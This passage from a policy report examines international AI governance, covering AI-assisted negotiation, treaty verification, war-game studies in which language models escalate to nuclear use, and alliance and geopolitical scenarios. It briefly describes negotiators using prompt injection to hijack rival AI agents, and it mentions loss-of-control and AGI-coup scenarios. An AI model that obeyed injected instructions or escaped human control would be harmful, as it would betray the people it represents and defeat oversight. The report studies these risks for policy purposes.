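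Domestic politics pulls governments in different directions. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, so presidents tend to make agreements on their own authority, which their successors can abandon. In Europe, industry complaints helped persuade the Commission in November 2025 to propose delaying parts of the AI Act. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), but if every government waited for the others, none would act.

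China's leaders have their own reason to want rules, since an AI that escaped human control would also be outside the Communist Party's control. In September China added loss of control to its official framework on AI safety, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, may therefore agree about some dangers even if they disagree about most other issues.

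### One central body or many?

A single world organisation for AI might solve some of these problems. States could no longer choose whichever forum suited them best. A small foreign ministry could follow one set of meetings instead of ten, and negotiators could trade concessions across subjects, such as chips for inspections. Companies might face one set of tests.

But a single body would probably be slow. Suppose it has 130 members, each with a 1% chance of objecting to any given draft, independently of the rest. Under a consensus rule, a draft would have a 27% chance of passing, compared with 90% if the body had ten members. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but then the United States and China might refuse to join, or leave after losing a vote. A central body can also fail all at once, as the WTO's appeals system did.

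In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found that a well-designed central body could do a great deal of good, but warned that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than having many bodies. This risk is serious for AI because governments would have to design the body before they knew what the technology could do.

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) argues for a loose set of overlapping regimes. With this arrangement, governments can move ahead on one subject without waiting for agreement on the rest, try different approaches, and replace one that fails. A separate regime can also be quick. Under the ozone treaty, for example, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without another round of ratification.

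Overlapping institutions suit AI better for now, mainly because no state with a frontier model is willing to give a central body real powers. They do little to verify or enforce compliance, but a central body without those powers would also do little. The choice can also vary by subject. A few capable institutes can develop testing methods, while rules on weapons need the participation of the states that build them.

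Reporting AI incidents is the best candidate for a single worldwide system, because warnings are relatively easy to send and become more useful as more states receive them. One model is the set of health rules, covering almost every country, that requires a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. But the WHO cannot send inspectors without permission, and in early 2020 it waited for information about the new coronavirus that Chinese laboratories already had.

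## Can AI help states reach and keep agreements?

Some gaps in international rules exist because negotiations are slow and cheating is hard to detect. AI could make bargaining easier and detection faster, but it does less to make governments reveal private information, such as the worst terms they would accept.

### Forecasting what a deal would do

Negotiators often disagree about what a proposal would do, as well as who should benefit. In the late 1970s, delegates to UN talks on the law of the sea argued over how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. They used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to test different fees and royalties, which helped them settle the financial terms. Delegates trusted the model partly because it came from a university rather than a delegation. The United States still refused to sign the finished convention, partly because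 of its mining rules, and four decades later no company was mining the deep seabed commercially.

AI could make such models cheaper and extend them to more subjects. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI, which sells such AI, report in *AI and International Security* (2026) that AI has become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Researchers usually test this by asking whether something will happen by a certain date, so that they can score the answers. They can't score a forecast of how a treaty would have worked if governments rejected it, so there is less evidence for this use.

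A shared forecast can narrow a dispute over facts, but it does not show how badly the other side needs a deal. Governments may also reject a forecast from a rival's model. If an American model predicted that an American plan for sharing chips would benefit everyone, Chinese officials would want to run their own model. Similar results would be reassuring, and if the results differed, the negotiators could at least compare the models' assumptions.

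### Finding terms that suit both sides

Suppose two governments are negotiating over steel tariffs and data rules, and each divides 10 points between the issues according to how much it cares about them. State A puts 8 on steel and 2 on data, and State B does the opposite. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points, but if A gets its way on steel and B on data, each gets 8.

*Adjusted winner*, a procedure devised by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, finds trades between two sides that value issues differently. Each side divides 100 points among the issues to report how much it values them, then wins the issues to which it gave more points than the other side did. The side with the higher total then gives up part of an issue until the reported scores are equal. An AI could search for similar trades across hundreds of issues and many parties far faster than human negotiators could.

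The procedure rewards some lies, though. If A reports valuing steel at 6 and data at 4, instead of its true 8 and 2, it still wins on steel and also gets a sixth of the data issue. Its true score rises to 8.3, while B's falls to 6.7. If both sides exaggerate so much that each seems to care more about the issue it values less, each wins that issue and gets only 2.

In the best-known experiment with AI mediation, members of the British public used the Habermas Machine, a system that a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.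 The system then simulates an election and shows the group the winning statements. The participants vote and write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the same figure. The AI took seconds, compared with several minutes for human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The system uses rankings, which Tessler and colleagues think are harder to manipulate than scores, because scores reward people who overstate how strongly they feel.

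Later work applied similar methods in a real conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The process combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. The participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of each side endorsed. That level of agreement is impressive in wartime, but the participants already worked for peace and did not have to give up territory or persuade a cabinet.

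In both experiments, people could approve a statement without having to act on it. Governments are already good at writing statements that don't require them to act, as the Pax Silica declaration shows. An AI that searches for wording everyone will accept might just produce more of them.

Mediation also takes people's time, because they still have to read and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Similar representatives could help a small foreign ministry follow ten sets of talks at once, if its ministers were willing to delegate that much.

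### What happens when AI agents bargain?

Early language models were poor negotiators. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 in which models often bargained irrationally, gave in to pressure or lost track of their goals. Specialised training has since improved their bargaining in trades between one buyer and one seller.

The tests have also become much larger. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Much of the standard advice for human negotiators still applied. For example, warm agents reached more deals, though dominant ones got more out of the deals they made. Some participants did well with *prompt injection*, which means inserting text that tricks the other side's model into following new instructions. A government that used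 an AI agent to negotiate would have to defend against this.

A more capable AI agent can negotiate better terms. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings with no human involved in the bargaining. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less. If this carried over to diplomacy, the states with the best models would gain at the expense of those without them.

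AI negotiators would probably have a smaller effect between governments, because the terms depend mostly on power. In Fearon's bargaining model, the side that loses least by waiting has the advantage. A very skilled AI negotiator would not make a small country less dependent on American chips, though it might help that country find something the United States needs from it.

Laboratory bargaining also leaves out much of what makes diplomacy difficult. The agents' instructions usually specify what each outcome is worth, and the exercise ends when they reach a deal. Governments argue internally about what they want, and someone at home may reject the deal. In October 2016, for example, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up a trade agreement between the EU and Canada that had taken years to negotiate. *TradeWar* (2026) comes closer to diplomacy by testing AI agents in trade negotiations, but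 it says it is not meant for real policy recommendations. It also warns that better methods of strategic persuasion could be misused in diplomacy.

### Could an AI talk a diplomat round?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid research time and the chance of a £1,000 prize.

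The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

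The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

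Diplomats are harder to persuade because they have weeks to study a proposal, colleagues and AI models to check its claims, and instructions they cannot change on their own. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, and treaty talks often last for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that results might differ in face-to-face talks.

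The results apply better to the people diplomats answer to. A government could use chatbots to turn another country's voters against a treaty shortly before a referendum, when even a brief effect would matter.

The companies that supply the models could have influence too, because they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. If an ally's officials used an American model to prepare for talks with Washington, they couldn't be sure whose interests its advice served.

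### Drafting and translating

Officials already describe drafting agreements as one use of AI. The Russian news site APN quotes Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, as telling a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026 that a negotiator can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position better. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal interpreted this as including drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine.

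APN also noted that it was unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, because he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, an American model. A negotiator who types a bargaining position into a foreign company's model may be revealing it to that company, and perhaps to that company's home government. This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described in payment networks.

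A Russian foreign ministry official said in November that the UN Secretariat uses AI for translation, meeting summaries, drafting and document searches, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Help with these routine tasks matters to small delegations that cannot afford many lawyers or interpreters.

Better AI translation would prevent some disputes over accidental ambiguities, but other ambiguities are deliberate. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text leaves unclear whether this means all the territories, while the French version can mean "from the territories". The British drafters had left out "the" on purpose, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. An AI would have spotted the discrepancy in seconds, but removing it might have prevented the Council from agreeing.

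### Watching for breaches

Once a treaty is in force, AI could help detect cheating sooner. Emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol bans, began rising around 2013, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China a year later, and emissions then fell. AI might have detected the rise sooner, but the world also had too few measuring stations to show where the gas was coming from.

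Trade records can give similar clues. If one country reports exporting far more of a controlled chip than its partner reports importing, some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. AI can compare millions of such records, though mismatches also come from honest mistakes and from goods that pass through a third country.

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) proposes replacing on-site inspections with satellite monitoring. Each side would mark its mobile missile launchers with codes visible from space, and would open selected missiles so the other side could count the warheads from orbit. Radar satellites can detect tyre tracks by comparing two passes over the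 same ground, and AI could alert analysts to unusual activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

This plan depends more on cooperation than on AI, because the inspected state has to display its weapons at the agreed time. Even then, satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, and a state could probably move a few weapons undetected.

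Some activities are even harder to watch from outside. War on the Rocks cites a comparison between missile silos, which are large and stay in place, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A treaty on technology like fermenters would still need inspectors inside the buildings, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

Governments may also prefer not to be monitored. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. Cheaper monitoring would help only where cost was the reason for the lack of oversight.

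### When most alarms are false

Suppose a treaty covers 2,000 sites and 1 in 100 is in breach. An AI system flags 95% of the breaches, but it also flags 5% of the sites that are complying. It finds 19 of the 20 breaches and raises 99 false alarms, so only 19 of its 118 flags, about 16%, are actual breaches.

The next table shows how much this depends on how common cheating is. The last row adds a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first's.

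| Sites in breach | Real breaches flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 190 | 90 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 100, after a second check | 18 | 5 | 78% |

A single alarm is weaker evidence of cheating when the parties comply more often. If a state has 20 sites and all of them comply, the system still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one in each round of checks. If the other parties followed a grim trigger strategy and stopped cooperating after any alarm, the treaty would probably collapse at once, even though nobody had cheated.

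A second check with independent errors cuts that risk to about 5%. But two systems that analyze the same satellite images may make the same mistakes. The error rates would also be uncertain because there are few confirmed breaches to test a system on. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raises a similar concern about AI warning systems for nuclear attack, which have almost no real cases to learn from and could give convincing false warnings.

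An alarm about cheating may be false, so parties to an agreement need a way to ask about it before they act. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission where each could question the other about suspicious activity. It met in private, so a government could explain itself without being publicly accused. Frequent false alarms also help a real cheater, who can dismiss a correct alarm as another mistake.

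A government is unlikely to punish a partner based on findings from a rival's software. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying compliance constructs to constrain counterspace capabilities* (2024) concludes that each party has to be able to check compliance without outside help. Few loosely allied states have their own spy satellites, so most would depend on the United States for the evidence. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. France and Germany were not convinced, and the claim turned out to be wrong. Commercial satellite images and open-weight models could let more governments check such claims themselves.

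### Can states know too much about each other?

Pruet and three colleagues argue that better information can make states either more or less dangerous. A government that knows little about its rival may fear the worst and strike first. One that knows a lot may become confident that it can win, or find a weakness in its rival's defences. The analysis is based partly on interviews, and the paper thanks 18 people, including OpenAI's chief economist. Most of the others are current or former American national security officials, so the study is a better guide to thinking in Washington than in allied capitals or Beijing.

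They also raise the possibility that AI could infer secrets from public information and, in an extreme case, roughly reconstruct what officials said in private. Unlike the other uses, this would directly address the problem of private information. If both sides could do it, bluffing would be pointless and they might settle sooner. If only one side could, it would know the other's minimum terms and could offer no more than that.

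Data that proves compliance can also help an attacker choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that constant AI tracking of nuclear forces could make states doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. Treaties can limit this risk by controlling what the parties show. Under a Federation of American Scientists plan, for instance, crews could cover the markings on missile launchers that leave base on patrol.

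### Settling disputes

Legal disputes between states can take years. The United States complained to the WTO about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and waited until 2019 for arbitrators to authorise tariffs on $7.5 billion of goods a year. AI could shorten such cases by searching the evidence and earlier rulings. It could also help governments avoid them by predicting the result.

Suppose a claim is worth 100 and going to court would cost each side 10. The complainant thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it will not settle for less than 70. The defendant thinks the complainant's chance is 50%, so it will pay at most 60, and they go to court. If both trusted a forecast of 65%, the complainant would accept anything above 55 and the defendant would pay up to 75, so they could settle for any amount in between.

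Researchers have begun to test AI on mediation. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses AI agents to act out 330 real civil disputes. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests AI mediators on fictionalized versions of real conflicts, with invented names. No government faces the consequences of the outcome in either study.

Predicting a ruling helps states settle only if the defendant expects to obey it. If the defendant can block any ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has no members, it risks only its legal costs of 10. It would pay no more than that to settle, however strong the case against it.

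## Does AI advice make crises between states more dangerous?

In a military crisis, governments may have only minutes to decide what to do. Erskine and Miller (2026), in their introduction to a set of studies on AI and going to war, explain that AI can influence a decision to use force by running automated defences or by informing the people who decide. It can inform them by summarising intelligence, listing options or predicting an opponent's next move. Prediction is probably the hardest of these. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Washington research centre CSET, warns that accurate models and direct data on human interactions are lacking. A missile's path, by contrast, follows physical laws.

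AI also speeds up military action. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in an American army corps, using the Maven system, matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. In the recent war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

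Faster warfare may leave allied leaders too little time to negotiate and compromise, as Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Allies that rely on the same AI could also make the same mistake. Suppose a rival is only holding an exercise, and five allies each ask an AI whether it is an attack. Each AI has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more allies get a false alarm is less than 1%. If all five use the same model and the same data, the chance that they all get one is 10%.

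One side may also misread the other's signals. If software sends a country's ships to sea within minutes of a warning, its rival may mistake this automatic precaution for a planned attack.

But AI could also prevent mistakes, because it could give leaders better information and does not get tired or panic. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

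### What happened when language models played leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most chose violent or nuclear actions in rare cases. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

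Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when it was losing.

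Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. This is worrying because leaders might want AI advice most when time is short. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

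The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Three countries launched all-out nuclear war in the tournament, two of them by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 80 games of each version.

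| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 43% |

A known last round is dangerous because either side can attack in it without losing anything later. Since both sides can expect an attack in that round, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Messages made attacks less common even though they were not binding, which is a mildly encouraging sign that crisis hotlines could help.

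### Testing the advice itself

A model that plays a ruthless leader might still give a real leader cautious advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations more directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They wrote 400 scenarios, varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions, and put these to seven models from 2024.

The advice depended on which country was asking. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Allies that ask the same model about the same crisis could therefore get different advice.

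The list of options also affected the advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but usually chose a threat of force when that was added as a third. An official who writes the list of options may therefore influence the advice as much as the choice of model does. The benchmark cannot show which advice was best, because the questions have no agreed correct answers. The published version (2026) added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

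*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, as did the students. The students were not experts, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The models also agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, which suggests that allies' errors would not be fully independent even if they bought models from different companies.

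### Why the simulations may exaggerate the danger

Several of these studies gave the models reasons to be aggressive. Chupilkin's prompt ranked attacking a passive opponent as the best possible outcome. Some of Payne's scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. The models also had no cities or careers to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

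Neither human players nor AI models have cities to lose in a war game, so comparing them under the same rules is useful. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with models in an imagined crisis near Taiwan. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by the scenario's wording.

The results therefore show that some models can give dangerous answers under some instructions, but not how often they would do so in a real crisis. They are also dated, since none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

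### Few simulations include a real alliance

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, by Adl and Williams (2026), comes closest to simulating a dispute inside an alliance. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, Russia and NATO as the United States pressed to acquire Greenland. Escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% of the total when the prompt stressed possible American coercion, and fell back to 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

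These figures have two limitations. About 12% of the games in the English sample behind them appear to come from a program that generated mock answers rather than from the models. The games also treated NATO as a single player, so its members never had to agree among themselves.

Other studies share this limitation. Solopova and colleagues included Japan, South Korea and the United States as separate players, but examined each country's choices rather than whether the three could act together. One of Payne's scenarios tested an alliance's credibility, but the allies appeared only in the storyline. Simulations in which several allies must consult before they act are rare, so there is little evidence about joint action, the problem that matters most to loosely allied states.

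### When people follow the advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its advice too readily. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to both errors than the public.

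That is somewhat reassuring, but the cadets were taking a survey that typically lasted 12 minutes, not commanding troops in a crisis. Reliable software may also make people less careful. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may find it hard to doubt a model that was right in a hundred exercises, even when it is wrong in a real crisis.

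Other people may ignore AI altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force. The findings suggest that people do not always consider the system's information.

Few studies have tested whether an ally's use of AI changes confidence in that ally. The closest evidence concerns threats from enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a nuclear threat is more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because people have less chance to back down. An article in War on the Rocks applies this argument to a Russian invasion of Estonia or Poland, in which Russia might use such a threat to keep NATO out.

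An automated promise to defend an ally might be more credible for the same reason. The ally would have less reason to fear abandonment but more reason to fear being drawn into a war, because a false alarm could start one that nobody had chosen.

### Eight minutes and 32 governments

Suppose radar shows cruise missiles eight minutes from a port in a NATO country, and the alliance will respond only if all 32 members agree. If each government independently has a 95% chance of deciding in time, the chance that all 32 will is 19%. At 99% each, it is still only 72%, and some governments that decide in time might decide against responding.

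The country under attack could defend itself without waiting, and other members could choose to help. But a joint response would need authority the members had agreed on beforehand. The next table compares three rules, using invented losses and assuming a 90% chance that the alarm is real.

| Rule | Loss if the attack is real | Loss if the alarm is false | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
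| Wait for every government | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| A commander may shoot down the missiles | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| A commander may also strike the launch site | 5 | 1,000 | 104.5 |

With these numbers, authority to shoot down the missiles is better than waiting if the chance of a real attack is above about 2%. Authority to strike the launch site as well is worth adding only if that chance is above 99.5%, because a mistake could start a war. A mistaken interception can also do serious harm, as the *Vincennes* case shows.

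NATO air defense already works roughly this way. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Dutch and Polish fighters shot some of them down that night, and the allies consulted afterwards.

Giving a commander authority in advance also has risks. An enemy that learns the rules can stay just below the threshold for a response, and rules written for missiles may not suit a cyberattack. NATO's top military commander has always been an American, so broader delegation would make the other members more dependent on the United States. And if the commander has only seconds to review an AI's recommendation, the members have in practice delegated the decision to software.

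In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli recommends that allies give their autonomous systems compatible authority that people can understand and reverse. This would help most with decisions to move forces or track a target, because a missile strike can't be reversed.

AI could also speed up consultation by sending all 32 governments the same evidence and a draft decision at once. But if one model prepared the evidence, they could all rely on the same mistake.

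### What governments have promised

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI that is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. An early draft also included a provision for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

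The United States, Britain and France had made that promise separately in 2022. It covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, so it goes further than requiring a person to give the launch order. But it does not specify which actions are critical. It might cover detecting a missile launch but not summarising a rival's speeches, even if an AI's summary convinces a president that war is coming.

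These promises and the ones American and Chinese leaders made in 2024 and 2026 do not set a minimum time for a person to review an AI's advice or require that person to see the evidence behind it. They also do not specify whose approval counts when allies fight together. If an American officer approved an AI's recommendation and a Norwegian drone carried out the strike, a human would have made the decision, even if nobody in Norway's government knew.

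## What kinds of international order could result?

AI could increase trade between allies or replace it, and it could strengthen the leading state or help weaker ones catch up. Nobody can predict how these effects will combine, so several groups of researchers have written scenarios describing how events could unfold under different assumptions. The studies differ mainly in which assumptions they vary.

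### Speed, and the gap between the best models and the rest

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes four possible worlds, depending on whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The frontier premium is how much better the top models are than free or inexpensive ones. A middle power should act differently in each world.

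In "Chokepoint World", AI progress is fast and the gap between the leading companies and their rivals is large. A few companies learn how to stop rivals from copying their models, more compute keeps producing much better AI, and export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. The United States then has a reason and the ability to keep the best systems to itself, as it briefly did in June 2026. Allies may lobby for privileged access, especially for their government agencies, but the public gets nothing close to the best models.

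Winter-Levy and colleagues name the other three worlds Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The table's first row follows their account of Chokepoint World. The other rows are this report's deductions from the two variables.

| Progress | Gap | Likely winners | Likely losers | Sensible strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Large | The leading state and suppliers it needs | States with no leverage over it | Hold a chokepoint |
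| Slow | Large | States the leader trusts | States it distrusts | Negotiate access and keep a backup |
| Fast | Small | States whose firms and ministries adapt quickly | States that depend on work AI can do | Adopt early and retrain workers |
| Slow | Small | States that use AI widely | Sellers of expensive models | Adopt, and buy from several suppliers |

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding leverage in the supply chain because it helps in almost every future, especially in the dangerous ones. They point to Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan's companies needed decades to reach the front of the industry. A country without a chokepoint today would need one most if progress were fast, but it would probably not have time to create one.

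Other kinds of leverage are quicker to build. The research organisation Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy shares in AI companies once they are publicly traded. Using American AI widely would also help, because the companies would lose more if they cut off a large customer. But these measures give middle powers leverage over the companies, and the order of June 2026 came from the US government.

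Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Hedging works well when the available AI systems are similarly capable, but if the gap between them is large, a country that loses access to a leading system is left with much worse alternatives.

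The two variables are also related. On the index Raschka used, the best open-weight model's lag of 93 days amounted to 31 points. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at 93 days, the gap would be 62 points. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that even a permanent two-month lag could compound, as countries with better models use them to do research and improve production. It also questions whether companies slightly behind the leaders can keep paying for the compute they need.

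### Who develops AGI, and who gains from it

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. They drafted the scenarios from existing research, then tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers and revised them.

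| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Many developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The United States comes out ahead in both scenarios in the first column, but its allies fare very differently. In the coalition scenario, the United States needs its allies' help to keep chips from China, and shared rules with the EU give American companies a larger market. Also in this scenario, AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so governments can let many people use it.

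In The New '90s, AGI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development. The United States also relies far less on other countries to stay ahead. Everyone else is more than a year behind, and Washington decides who gets access. The allies' position in these two scenarios therefore depends mostly on whether AI favours attackers and where companies can make chips, neither of which allies can settle by treaty.

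An alliance can also weaken because of trouble inside its leading state. In Authoritarian Advantage, unemployment, disinformation and unrest preoccupy the US government. It turns to protectionism, which strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

The table has no column for a world in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues mention this possibility but include it in the first two columns, because such gains usually favour one side. For a middle power it could be one of the worst outcomes, since two strengthened rivals could make deals that affect it without consulting it. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman calls November's meeting in Shenzhen, which Russia's president also attended, "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which American, British and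 Soviet leaders bargained over Europe's future. Rachman found the meeting chilling even though the three presidents agreed on nothing significant.

### What if the leader keeps pulling ahead?

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic about middle powers. It assumes that states do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI development and that access to AI matters far more than anything else. In this scenario, once AI has automated most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. The leader's advantage can then only grow, until the leader can decisively overpower everyone else.

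A middle power can neither compete seriously in such a race nor make a superpower stop. In a LessWrong post, Eva B, who worked on the model, writes that such a country may be left with the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping that the winner will respect its sovereignty. This works only if the superpower wins without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then leaves its ally alone. If each step had an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, all three would succeed only about half the time. Eva B and her colleagues have since proposed a binding agreement among middle powers as an alternative.

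The model assumes that states do not coordinate, so its results are not evidence that coordination would fail. It also assumes that one factor decides nearly everything, which is doubtful. Fearon's argument about factories and trained forces implies that better AI would increase a state's power more slowly, and a follower that can steal or copy the best models would not necessarily fall further behind.

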